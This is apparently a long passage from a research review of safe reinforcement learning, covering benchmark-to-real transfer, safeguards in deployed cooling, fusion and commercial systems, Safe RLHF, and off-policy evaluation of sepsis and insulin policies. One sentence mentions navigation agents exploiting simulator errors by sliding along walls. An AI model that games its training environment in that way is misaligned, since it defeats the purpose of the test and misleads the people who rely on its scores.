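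Another difference is that the demonstration-trained policies in these studies were trained without a cost limit. When safe reinforcement learning methods all finish just under their limit, ranking them by cost depends on tiny differences. This happened in Han and Feng's sim-to-sim test on PointGoal2, where the Spearman correlation between the five methods' training costs and their costs in the altered simulator was exactly zero. On their driving task, where the training costs differed more, the correlation was 0.8. Five methods are too few for a firm conclusion, but this contrast is what one would expect if the limit had made the methods' costs too similar to rank reliably.

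Real tests can also produce the least data on the most dangerous policies, because researchers sensibly limit risky tests. While gathering real results for SIMPLER, the operators stopped testing one policy on the drawer tasks after two trials because they thought it might damage the robot. Kadian and colleagues limited each run to 40 collisions for the same reason.

### The experiment that would fill the gap

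None of these studies correlates violation rates in simulation with violation rates on real robots across a range of safe reinforcement learning algorithms. The hardware tests of SPiDR come closest, but they compare only a few methods and mainly check whether each one met the limit.

A suitable experiment could use a small wheeled robot and a laboratory version of PointGoal1. The hazards could be circles painted on the floor, with an overhead camera to count the time steps the robot spends inside them. This would give Safety Gym's Point robot the physical counterpart it lacks, and entering a circle would do no damage. A second task with padded obstacles would test collisions, which simulators tend to model less accurately.

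The researchers would train perhaps ten algorithms in a simulator of that robot, tuning each with equal effort and running five seeds per algorithm. They would have to fix the simulator's settings before the real trials, so nobody could adjust them afterwards to improve the correlation. With ten algorithms, a Spearman correlation above about 0.56 would be unlikely to arise by chance, but with only five it would have to be at least 0.9.

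Forty real runs for each of the 50 policies would make 2,000 runs, four times as many as in the Jackal test. The 200 runs per algorithm would be enough to distinguish a violation rate of 2 per cent from one of 8 per cent, if an algorithm's five policies behaved similarly. Automation could make this many runs practical. *AutoEval* (2025) describes a system that tests policies on a real robot arm with little human help, and a wheeled robot that can drive itself back to the start should be easier to automate than an arm that has to put objects back.

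For each algorithm, the researchers would report reward, average cost and the share of episodes without a violation, both in simulation and on the robot. They would also count how many policies that met the cost limit in simulation still met it on the robot, since a correlation can't show this.

Researchers should compare the algorithms' ranking on the real robot with their rankings in a simulator of that robot and on Safety-Gymnasium. If only the robot's simulator predicted the real ranking, engineers would have good reason to build a simulator of their own robot before choosing an algorithm. If both predicted it, engineers would have much more reason to rely on published benchmark tables than the current evidence gives them.

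## What keeps deployed reinforcement learning systems within their limits, and did the benchmarks play a part?

Companies and research centres have used reinforcement learning to cool buildings, heat fusion plasmas, bid in advertising auctions and restock warehouses. In the best-documented cases, the policy controls only a few settings, and fairly ordinary engineering keeps it within limits: caps on each command, checks by an older controller, and people who can switch the policy off. The safe reinforcement learning benchmarks seem to have contributed little. Some of these safeguards predate Safety Gym, and the developers of a video-compression system tried a Lagrangian method but dropped it.

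### Random exploration on a live server floor

In 2018, Lazic, Lu and colleagues, in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, described a program that learned to cool a large working data centre, starting with almost no knowledge of it. It controlled the fan speed and water valve of each of several dozen cooling units. For the first three hours, it changed these settings at random, within limits:

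$$u_{t+1} = \max\big(u_{\min}, \min(u_{\max},\, u_t + v_t)\big), \qquad v_t \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\Delta, \Delta)$$

Here $u_t$ is a fan speed or valve opening, $u_{\min}$ and $u_{\max}$ are the ends of its safe range, and $\Delta$ is the largest change allowed in one 30-second step. If a fan may run at 30 to 50 per cent of full speed and change by at most 5 points per step, a fan at 48 per cent can go no higher than 50 per cent in the next step. Lazic and colleagues took the safe ranges from past operation and limited the size of each change because sudden changes can wear out the hardware.

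They then fitted a simple linear model to the data. Every 30 seconds, the program used this model to plan the cheapest sequence of settings, carried out only the first step, and planned again. The program learned more from the three hours of exploration than from a week of records from the old controllers, which had kept conditions so steady that the records contained little information about other settings. At similar water temperatures and server loads, the controller trained on the exploration data cost 3 to 11 per cent less to run than the one trained on the records.

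This is the safe exploration problem that Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym to study a year later. Here, engineers solved it by limiting the commands, without training the system to recognize harm. This worked because they already knew which fan speeds were harmless and because a server room warms up slowly. A robot arm working next to people may have no range of movements that is harmless wherever they stand.

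### Filtering actions before they reach the plant

Google also used a learned system to run the cooling plants of several data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) lists eight safety mechanisms. The program discards any action whose effects it can't predict confidently, and the data centre's local control system checks each remaining command against its own limits. If the program breaks a limit anyway, control passes automatically to a neutral state. The old rules remain available as a backup, and operators can take over at any time. Google also kept the program within a narrower operating range than the plant allowed, which gave up some of the possible savings. Energy efficiency was 12 per cent better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30 per cent better nine months later.

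Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, adapted this approach to a university campus and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Their program, BCOOLER, chose 12 settings every five minutes, such as water temperatures and which machines to run. It had to respect 59 constraints on the settings and 24 on later sensor readings. At each step, it worked as follows:

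1. It sampled about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied all 59 constraints on settings.
2. For each combination, several neural networks predicted the energy use and the most extreme value that each of the 24 readings would reach.
3. It discarded every combination for which $\mu + \alpha\sigma > u$ for any reading, where $\mu$ is the networks' average prediction, $\sigma$ is how much they disagree, $u$ is the limit, and $\alpha$ sets how cautious to be.
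4. From the rest, it usually chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, and occasionally tried another to learn more.
5. The building's own management system checked the choice and could change it before it reached the equipment.

Suppose the water must stay below 7°C and $\alpha$ is 2 (these numbers are invented). One combination has a prediction of 6.5°C and a disagreement of 0.3, so it scores 7.1 and the program discards it. Another has a warmer prediction of 6.6°C but a disagreement of 0.1, so it scores 6.8 and passes.

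Like the variance penalty in SPiDR, this test misses any error that all the networks share. The building system's check is valuable because it doesn't depend on the networks' predictions.

Luo and colleagues alternated daily between BCOOLER and the existing controller for three months at each site. BCOOLER used 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other, and satisfied the constraints on sensor readings about as often as the old controller. Some limits turned out to be so tight that both controllers broke them, and some combinations of rules left no permitted action, so engineers and building managers had to revise the rules during the project.

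The paper also explains why the team didn't train a policy network under constraints, as most benchmark methods do. That would have required carefully tuning the trade-offs between energy use and dozens of constraints, and the team found it very hard to get managers to say how much weight a violation should carry. A Lagrangian method sets that weight automatically, but it needs a lot of data, including data from violations. The team had no accurate simulator, and each building produced only about 300 data points a day. At one step every five minutes, the 10 million steps that Ray and colleagues gave their Point robot would take 95 years.

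A filter also makes limits easy to change. BCOOLER's networks predict the water temperature itself, so if a manager lowers the limit from 7°C to 6.5°C, the program can apply the new limit at the next step. A policy trained to satisfy the old limit would normally need more training.

### Newer cooling systems

Two later systems rely more on what the policy learned. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy entirely on past records of a commercial data centre and then let it control the cooling units in its server rooms. A room with 11 units has 22 settings. They put safety into the reward by subtracting a penalty for each temperature sensor, proportional to

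$$\ln\big(1 + e^{\,T - \rho}\big)$$

where $T$ is the temperature and $\rho$ the limit. The penalty is 0.13 at two degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit, and 2.13 at two degrees above. It therefore gives the policy a reason to stay some way below the limit. A Safety Gym cost, by contrast, is zero right up to the edge of a hazard.

Zhan and colleagues' policy saved 14 to 21 per cent of the cooling energy at a commercial site over 2,000 hours of experiments, without any violation. This is one of the strongest published safety records for a learned policy on industrial equipment. But if violations occur independently at a constant rate, 2,000 hours without one are still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a rate as high as one about every four weeks. The site could not tolerate violations, so Zhan and colleagues compared their method with others on a small testbed of 22 servers.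 The 2,000 hours therefore don't show how another method would have done at the commercial site.

Some evidence favours filters over penalties. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey, reports on an approach that first trained a policy to imitate an existing controller and then corrected its unsafe actions as it ran. This led to far fewer temperature violations than putting penalties in the reward.

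Meta trained its policy in a simulator and then deployed it, a rare industrial case of the kind of transfer that benchmarks are supposed to inform. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes the simulator as a physics model of the company's data centres, including their geometry, materials and cooling equipment. The policy sets only the amount of air supplied, while the existing building system still controls temperature and humidity. In a pilot that began in 2021, the policy cut the energy used by the supply fans by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent on average, and Meta reports that temperatures never went out of specification. By 2024 the company was extending the approach to its other existing data centres.

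Zhan and colleagues wrote that inaccurate simulators make simulation-trained policies "hardly deployable" in data centres. Meta's pilot shows that this claim is too strong, at least for a policy that chooses one setting. But the pilot is not evidence that results from general benchmark suites transfer, because Meta simulated its own buildings.

Despite these successes, *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes deep reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres as still in its early stages. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be of little use in predicting what another operator would save.

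### Fusion plasmas

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine plasma hot enough for nuclear fusion. In 2022, Degrave and colleagues trained policies in a physics simulator and used them to control the shape of the plasma in the TCV tokamak in Switzerland. They hand-designed rewards and rules for ending training episodes early to steer the policies away from conditions that the simulator modelled badly. SPiDR later addressed the same problem by comparing simulators.

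The approach has since spread to other machines and tasks. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) covers an agent trained in a simulator for the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego and its integration into the machine's existing control system. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) addresses the plasma's vertical position, and *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (2026) addresses controlling several quantities at once.

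In *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026) worked on the harder problem of controlling how temperature and rotation vary across the plasma. Physics simulators model this unreliably, so the team trained neural networks on about 16,000 past DIII-D experiments and used them as a simulator. Their policy adjusts the gas supply and the power of the particle beams and microwaves that heat the plasma.

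Sonker and colleagues found a large sim-to-real gap in the sensors. The training data contained smooth measurements that physicists had reconstructed after each shot, but a live controller receives rougher estimates. The team therefore trained another network to turn the smooth measurements into realistic live ones. In simulated rotation tests with live-style measurements, policies trained with this converter scored −405, compared with −1,032 for policies trained without it (closer to zero is better). Without a test that imitated the live sensors, they could easily have missed this problem.

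The final policy then controlled two real shots, for about 2.5 seconds each. Its typical error was 20 per cent of the target for rotation and 52 per cent for electron temperature, which stayed too high on average. In the rotation shot, the measurements contained a large spike that Sonker and colleagues attribute mostly to faulty diagnostics. The policy reduced the beam power in response, and overshot. Sonker and colleagues describe the two shots as demonstrations, not statistical evidence. They also note that sensors and actuators often drop out in real experiments but never did in training.

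The training had no cost limit. The reward included a penalty for changes in plasma pressure, but the paper reports tracking errors, not a rate of safety violations.

### Bids, prices and stock

The largest deployments are commercial, and a failure there usually costs money, not lives. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, reviews field uses outside robotics and finds that few have adequate documentation. In those that do, the learned part is usually small:

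| System | What the learned part sets | What limits it | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's advertising bids | A couple of dozen parameters of an existing bidding formula | Only the parameters go live, after training on recorded data | Performance up 0.17% and 0.16% in two tests |
| DiDi's ride dispatch | The estimated future value of having a driver in a given place | The existing matching program still assigns drivers | Driver income up 1.3% across five cities |
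| A Chinese hotel chain | The average discount | An optimisation program allocates rooms to booking channels | Revenue per available room up 11.8% at five hotels |
| Tmall's end-of-season pricing | A product's price, from its historical range | Training starts from the decisions of human specialists | A profit, where comparable products priced by hand made a loss |
| Tmall's restocking | The target stock level | The order is the target minus existing stock, never below zero | Stock turns over one to two days faster, with no more shortages |

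Rawat observes that gains over a good existing system are typically 1 or 2 per cent. Benchmark comparisons often report much larger differences, partly because their baselines are weaker than a system a company has tuned for years.

Meta explored cautiously with its bidding system because a badly trained policy could lose millions of dollars within hours. To collect varied data, the team multiplied each bid by a random factor that usually changed it by about 5 per cent and never by more than 50 per cent. Even this lowered performance by about half a per cent during the two weeks of collection.

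The team used a simulator to choose among trained versions. The chosen version beat the existing formula by more than 0.5 per cent in the simulator and by about a third as much in the live tests. If the two measures are comparable, the simulator's ranking of the chosen version above the existing formula held in the live tests, but its scores overstated the improvement.

Single-agent benchmarks cannot show how a policy will behave once many copies of it are running, a problem that appeared in Alibaba's advertising auctions. A bidding policy increased purchases per unit of cost by 35 per cent when ten advertisers with separate keywords used it. When a thousand competing advertisers used it, the gain was only 6 per cent, because each policy pushed up the others' costs. Adding a shared reward for the group raised the gain to 13 per cent. Delivery robots or cars that passed their tests alone could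 also behave differently when many of them run the same policy.

### A Lagrangian method that engineers tried and dropped

Rawat also describes MuZero-RC, which DeepMind and YouTube developed for video compression. For each frame, the policy picks a number from 0 to 255 that sets how heavily to compress it, aiming for the best picture quality with a data rate below a target. Its developers formulated this as a CMDP, so the formal problem for this deployed system was almost the same as in the benchmark suites.

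The first version combined the planning algorithm with a Lagrangian method, which was hard to tune and performed badly in evaluation, partly because no single penalty suited every video and target. A penalty that keeps a fast football match under its limit might needlessly degrade an interview with little movement.

Instead, they scored each of the policy's attempts against its own past results. For each video and target, the training program keeps a running average of past overshoots (how far the data rate exceeded the target) and past quality. It compares overshoot first, then quality, and gives a new attempt +1 if it beats the average and −1 if it doesn't. On 3,062 test videos, this policy exceeded the target by more than 5 per cent in 2.0 per cent of cases, compared with 6.1 per cent for the standard controller. In a live trial on part of YouTube's traffic, it used 4 per cent less data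 on average.

This is evidence against using one automatically adjusted penalty across very different tasks, but not against Lagrangian methods in general. The replacement is mathematically equivalent to a Lagrangian method with the penalty fixed at 1, if the state includes the policy's past record. An occasional overshoot in a video file is harmless, so the result provides little evidence about constraints on injuries or damage.

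### Language models with a learned cost

Reinforcement learning also shapes many language models before release. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then trains to earn a high predicted reward. According to Rawat, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, this way, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. OpenAI did not set a separate cost limit.

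In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai and colleagues asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. They used a Lagrangian method to train the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping the predicted cost below a limit. After three rounds of this training on Alpaca-7B, a small open model, the share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53 to 2.5 per cent, and human judges also preferred the final model for its helpfulness.

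This is probably the clearest case of a standard benchmark method being used outside robot simulators, and the team included Jiaming Ji, the lead author of Safety-Gymnasium. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to be harmless, but that condition was too hard to train with, so they limited the average cost instead. This has the familiar weakness that some harmful answers are still allowed. The cost is also a neural network's estimate, so an answer that the cost model wrongly rates as harmless passes too.

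*Safe RLHF* reports a research experiment, not a deployed product. Many developers of commercial chatbots publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell whether they use a separate cost limit.

### Why the benchmark methods are mostly missing

None of the cooling, fusion or commercial systems described here is reported to use any of the constrained methods that the safety suites compare, such as Constrained Policy Optimization, FOCOPS or PPO-Lagrangian. Several use general algorithms that also appear in the suites, such as the plain PPO that Sonker and colleagues trained with. The suites add a test of safety, but no team cites a good safety score from them as its reason for choosing a method.

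Timing is part of the explanation, since Google's cooling systems were running before Safety Gym existed and BCOOLER inherited its core algorithm from them. But timing can't explain the choices of Zhan and colleagues in 2025 or Sonker and colleagues in 2026. Rawat doesn't count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because no public source shows whether it learned a policy or only made predictions, though Luo and colleagues call its algorithm similar to their own.

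A better explanation is that the suites test different constraints from the ones engineers work with. Most suites limit an average over episodes, which Bloor and colleagues consider inadequate for most engineering systems. They recommend combining reinforcement learning with established control methods. In one design they review, a learned policy sets the production schedule and a conventional predictive controller underneath it enforces the constraints. The cooling plants and the DiDi dispatcher divide the work in much the same way. An engineer with such a controller has little need for a policy that has learned to stay within the limit by itself.

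Benchmarks had some influence, though more through their lists of difficulties than through their rankings. Jerry Li, Cosmin Paduraru and Daniel Mankowitz worked on both BCOOLER and the Real-World RL suite. Luo and colleagues note that earlier work by Dulac-Arnold and others had already identified several of the problems they met in the buildings. Deployments also seem to have informed the benchmark, since the suite's designers drew their list from real applications.

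The sensitivity to settings seen in benchmarks also appears in deployments. At Alibaba, an ordinary policy-learning algorithm, PPO, needed 32 configurations before it beat a rival method at restocking. When the team built the standard stock formula into the policy, it needed only seven. The CRAX experiments showed the same fragility on simulated robots, but Alibaba's remedy came from inventory theory and would not help there.

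Newer industry-specific benchmarks may have a more direct role. *LC-Opt* (2025) simulates the liquid cooling of a supercomputer, and its designers present it as the first phase of a deployment plan, in which they would develop both the policy and its guardrails before any tests on hardware or live data. This approach would test the policy and guardrails together, as operators deploy them, whereas the Safety Gym family scores only the policy.

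### Failed, stopped or never tried

The good record of deployed systems does not show that their policies would be safe without safeguards. BCOOLER might have broken many more limits without its filter, or the filter might hardly ever have mattered. Luo and colleagues couldn't remove safeguards one at a time to find out, because the weather kept changing and three months was too short for a fair comparison. Operators could learn a lot by publishing how often the safeguards intervene. If a filter blocks one command in ten, the system depends heavily on it, and fixing any gap in the filter becomes urgent.

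Companies also tend to deploy reinforcement learning where conditions change slowly, data is plentiful and a working fallback exists. Success in a cooling plant is therefore weak evidence that a method would work on a crowded pavement.

Some variants failed in live tests. YouTube's recommender learned from records of earlier recommendations, and its engineers capped how much weight any one record could have. When they loosened the cap, viewing time fell by 0.5 per cent. DiDi's dispatcher raised driver income on average but lowered it by 0.7 per cent in one of the smaller cities. Both were failures to improve a business measure, and the engineers found them through reversible controlled trials.

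Other systems ended for reasons unrelated to the policy. In 2020, Bellemare and colleagues reported on a policy that kept internet balloons near a target by moving them up and down to catch different winds. They had trained it in simulation, and in a 39-day experiment over the Pacific it did better than the existing controller. Alphabet closed Loon, the company that flew the balloons, in early 2021 because the business was not viable, so nobody could observe the policy over many years of service.

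For many domains, the public record doesn't show what keeps deployed systems within their limits or whether benchmarks played a part. The table of confirmed deployments in Rawat's survey has no entry for power grids or self-driving cars. The survey deliberately excludes robotics, which may explain why cars are missing, and companies don't have to publish what they run. The grid and driving tasks in the benchmark studies, such as SafeOR-Gym's generators and Han and Feng's traffic problem, exist only in simulators, so they can't show what happens in deployment. Medicine is also missing from the table, but researchers in that field have long records of treatments that doctors actually gave.

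The same caution applies to the benchmark algorithms themselves, because no published case shows FOCOPS or P3O either failing or succeeding in a factory. MuZero-RC's developers tested a Lagrangian method and rejected it, which is real but narrow evidence. Most of the algorithms at the top of the benchmark tables have no public record of controlling industrial equipment.

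## What has been shown in medicine, where new policies can seldom be tried on patients?

Researchers have judged learned policies for treating sepsis almost entirely from the records of patients who received usual care, so nobody knows whether these policies would save lives. Researchers have tested learned insulin dosing in small human trials. Some health apps let an algorithm learn directly on their users, because a bad decision usually leads to nothing worse than an unwelcome message.

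### Scoring a policy from other people's decisions

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from data gathered under another policy, in this case the doctors'. The usual technique is importance sampling. It gives a patient's outcome more weight if the new policy would have been more likely than the doctors to choose the treatments that the patient received. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, write the estimate for $N$ patients as

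$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n R_n, \qquad w_n = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doc}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $R_n$ is the outcome for patient $n$ (for example, +100 for survival and −100 for death), $s_t$ is the patient's recorded condition at step $t$, and $a_t$ is the treatment. The two $\pi$s are the probabilities that the new policy and the doctors would choose that treatment.

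This works well for a single decision. Suppose doctors give a drug to 25 per cent of patients in a certain condition and the new policy would give it to 50 per cent. Each patient who got the drug counts double, and each who didn't counts two thirds. With enough patients, the estimate is correct.

The ratios multiply over a longer treatment. After ten such steps, a patient who got the drug every time has a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, while one who never got it has a weight of 0.017. The first patient therefore counts as much as 59,049 patients like the second. If the doctors' decisions are independent, only about one patient in a million gets the drug at all ten steps, so most datasets contain no such patient, and including one changes the estimate sharply.

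Many learned policies always choose the same treatment for the same condition. A patient's weight is then zero unless the doctors chose the same treatment as the policy at every step. Gottesman and colleagues trained such a policy on records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, it chose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Of the 3,855 patients in the test data, an average of 25 had a weight above zero. Those patients stayed for 3.7 steps on average, while the typical stay was 13. Even for a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice, only 167 patients had a weight above zero.

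The basic formula, which divides by $N$, gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. Researchers therefore usually divide by the sum of the weights instead. This keeps the estimate within the range of real outcomes but introduces some bias. It also makes unreliable estimates harder to spot, because an estimate based on 25 patients now looks reasonable.

### How a policy of giving no treatment can win

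Gottesman and colleagues found that a weighted estimator of this kind made never giving fluid or vasopressors look like the best policy.

An invented example shows why. Of 100 patients, 60 are mildly ill, get no drugs, and have a 5 per cent death rate. The other 40 are severely ill, all get drugs, and have a 40 per cent death rate. The overall death rate under the doctors' decisions is 19 per cent. To evaluate a policy of no treatment, importance sampling keeps only the untreated patients, so it predicts a death rate of 5 per cent. The records contain no severely ill patients who went without drugs, so reweighting them cannot show how such patients would fare.

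Hidden confounding is a different problem, in which something missing from the records affects both the treatment and the outcome. It can mislead even when treated and untreated patients look alike in the records. Suppose 100 patients have identical records, but 50 of them look worse to an experienced doctor. The doctor gives those 50 a drug that cuts their risk of death from 50 to 40 per cent. The other 50 get nothing and have a risk of 10 per cent. The records show 40 per cent of treated patients dying and 10 per cent of untreated ones, so withholding the drug from everyone seems better, with a predicted death rate of 10 per cent. The true rate under that policy would be 30 per cent, compared with 25 per cent under the doctor.

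If the data omit a confounder, more records of the same kind would give the same wrong answer. A statistical test cannot establish that the data include every confounder, so Gottesman and colleagues recommend asking clinicians what is missing. They had seen the danger when training policies, which tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm favored minimal treatment, which doctors had hardly ever tried on them.

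### The AI Clinician and its critics

Later in 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented the best-known medical policy of this kind in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Three of them had also worked on Gottesman's paper, and the set-up was much the same, with four-hour steps and 25 combinations of doses. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 groups, built 500 versions of the model from the records of one American teaching hospital, and kept the version with the highest lower confidence limit on its estimated value. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals.

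The policy's estimated value there was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. Without the discount for later outcomes, these values correspond to death rates of about 8 and 22 per cent. That would be an extraordinary improvement from adjusting the doses of two existing treatments, especially since, according to the paper, all attempts to develop new sepsis treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years.

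Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in the AI Clinician paper's own charts, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. They argued that the evaluation counted patients who died despite good care against the doctors, but ignored the same patients when scoring the AI if it would have treated them differently. They also objected to the four-hour steps, because a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover on vasopressors within that time, and the averaged record then shows someone with normal pressure receiving the drug.

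Jeter and colleagues rebuilt the system with one-hour steps and data from 5,366 patients. Their version advised no treatment for one patient while that patient's blood pressure stayed below the recommended target for hours.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that this was a different model from theirs, trained on a small and unusual part of the data, and that one hand-picked patient proves nothing. They agreed that the no-drug policy scores well because the method keeps only the healthiest patients, but argued that the same effect can't explain their own policy's score, because their policy gives more vasopressors than doctors do. They reported that in 513 of the 750 groups, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5 per cent of the time.

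The reply deals well with the rebuilt model, and the AI Clinician clearly isn't a no-drug policy. But the reply doesn't solve the main problem, which is that if the estimator can give a high score to withholding all treatment, a high score is weak evidence for any other policy. The 5 per cent figure helps less than it seems to because it concerns single decisions. If doctors agree with a policy 5 per cent of the time, independently at each step, only one patient in 8,000 gets the policy's treatment for three steps in a row.

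Komorowski and colleagues also showed that their patient model was accurate for existing care. When they simulated the doctors' decisions, 22.47 per cent of virtual patients died, compared with 22.5 per cent in reality. This test is like checking a robot simulator with the policy that produced its data. In Gottesman's similar model, the learned policy had a predicted value of about 70, which would require every patient to survive and leave intensive care in less than half the usual time.

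The original paper also argued that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were closest to the AI's. Gottesman and colleagues had already found the same pattern for a policy that picks doses at random and for one that never treats anybody. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so any policy that mostly recommends small doses will appear to be right. Komorowski and colleagues later acknowledged another flaw in their chart, which averages over each patient's stay, so a patient who got a litre more fluid than the AI recommended and then a litre less counts as a perfect match.

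*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) presents another approach to sepsis treatment but leaves out statistical off-policy evaluation, on the grounds that an obviously bad policy could score very well.

Komorowski and colleagues always said the AI Clinician needed prospective trials, and in 2019 they called it "nowhere near ready" as a medical device. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a plan to test it in two NHS trusts in shadow mode, where the system makes recommendations that the doctors on duty don't see. According to MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of a trial registration, this stage showed batches of patient data to off-duty doctors. The next stage would put the system at the bedside in four intensive-care units and ask doctors whether they would change a prescription because of it. AI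 Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2*, another copy of the registration, lists a planned enrolment of 64, a planned end date of June 2023, and no update since February 2023. Neither copy contains results or any sign that a patient received a dose on the AI Clinician's advice.

Researchers have also tested how doctors react to the advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 written patient scenarios. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, doctors examined mannequins in a simulation suite and received both safe and unsafe recommendations. Such experiments can show whether a doctor would catch a dangerous suggestion, which matters if the system relies on doctors to block unsafe advice, but not whether the policy's ordinary suggestions help patients.

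### When to start vasopressin

The most prominent recent study is about a narrower question. Patients in septic shock usually get norepinephrine first, and doctors disagree about when to add a second drug, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on records of 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals to decide every hour whether to start vasopressin. They then evaluated the policy on records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

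The policy would have given vasopressin to 87 per cent of these patients, while doctors gave it to 31 per cent. It would also have started vasopressin when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine (a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, against 0.37). After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of death were 19 per cent lower when doctors' decisions matched the policy's (odds ratio 0.81, 95 per cent interval 0.73 to 0.91).

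No patient in the study was treated on the policy's advice. The result therefore depends on whether the adjustment captured everything important, and Kalimouttou and colleagues measured how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain it away. This is the E-value:

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR - 1)}$$

where $RR$ is the risk ratio, inverted if it is below 1. For a common outcome, the square root of the odds ratio roughly equals the risk ratio, so 0.81 becomes 0.90, its inverse is 1.11, and $E$ is 1.46. A hidden factor that made both survival and agreement with the policy 1.46 times as likely could account for the whole benefit. By the same formula, a factor of about 1.27 would be enough to stretch the confidence interval to no effect.

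Factors of this size are plausible. For example, a team that controls the source of an infection quickly may also start vasopressin early, and the data didn't include when the source was controlled. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, add that the data lacked antibiotic treatment and bacterial culture results.

The finding was also sensitive to settings, like the rankings in CRAX. It was no longer statistically significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues used two-hour steps, weighted each part of the reward equally, or lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95. On 628 held-out patients from the Californian hospitals, the importance-sampling estimate of the policy's advantage was 15, with an interval from −48 to 129. However, the policy's advantage was consistent across the three outside datasets, and two checks for false associations found none.

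Murray and colleagues also criticise the reward, which subtracts 20 points for a death and adds 1 for each reduction in norepinephrine, so 20 small reductions could offset a death. SafeOR-Gym's combined cost has the same weakness. Murray and colleagues also think the simple rules the study used for comparison start vasopressin too late to be a fair test.

They consider the benefit larger than expected from randomised trials of vasopressin-type drugs, which give a risk ratio for death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. The gap is smaller than it looks, because an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 0.90, which lies inside that interval. But the interval also includes no benefit, and the trials mostly tested whether to give the drug, not when.

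A randomised trial is now testing when to start vasopressin. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes a comparison in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho between starting it at a norepinephrine-equivalent dose of 0.1 and starting it at 0.4. The learned policy's median and the doctors' median both fall between these thresholds. The trial doesn't use the policy, but if the lower threshold saves no lives, the case for the policy will be much weaker. If it does save lives, hospitals may get most of the benefit from the simple rule of starting at 0.1.

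HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the researchers plan to use their model in real clinical settings. Other researchers keep producing policies from old records. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) did so for steroid doses, using two of the same American databases.

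### Insulin, from virtual patients to real ones

Insulin dosing is easier to study than sepsis treatment because blood glucose shows the effect of a dose within hours. With a sepsis policy, it may take 90 days to find out whether the patient lived, and that outcome doesn't show which of a dozen decisions mattered.

Researchers on type 1 diabetes also have a respected simulator, UVA/Padova. It models how the body absorbs meals and insulin and regulates glucose, along with the glucose sensor and the pump. *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends it for training because early trial and error would be impractical in a clinic. The paper describes the simulator as accepted by the FDA, the American medicines regulator, and available for pre-clinical trials. These come before tests on people, so good simulator results can support a request to begin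 human trials but can't replace them.

Accepting a simulator for testing is also different from accepting it for training. A conventional dosing formula is only tested on the virtual patients, but a reinforcement learning agent is also trained on them, so it can learn to exploit the simulator's errors, as the navigation agents in Habitat did when they slid along walls. A policy trained in UVA/Padova should at least be tested in a different simulator before anyone relies on its score.

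*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023) reports the clearest human test of learned dosing. Its system, RL-DITR, recommends insulin doses and learns by interacting with a model of the patient rather than with that simulator. Testing moved in stages from simulation to hospital patients. The average error in the system's doses was 1.10 units during development and 1.18 units in the later comparison with doctors, in which it did better than junior and mid-level physicians.

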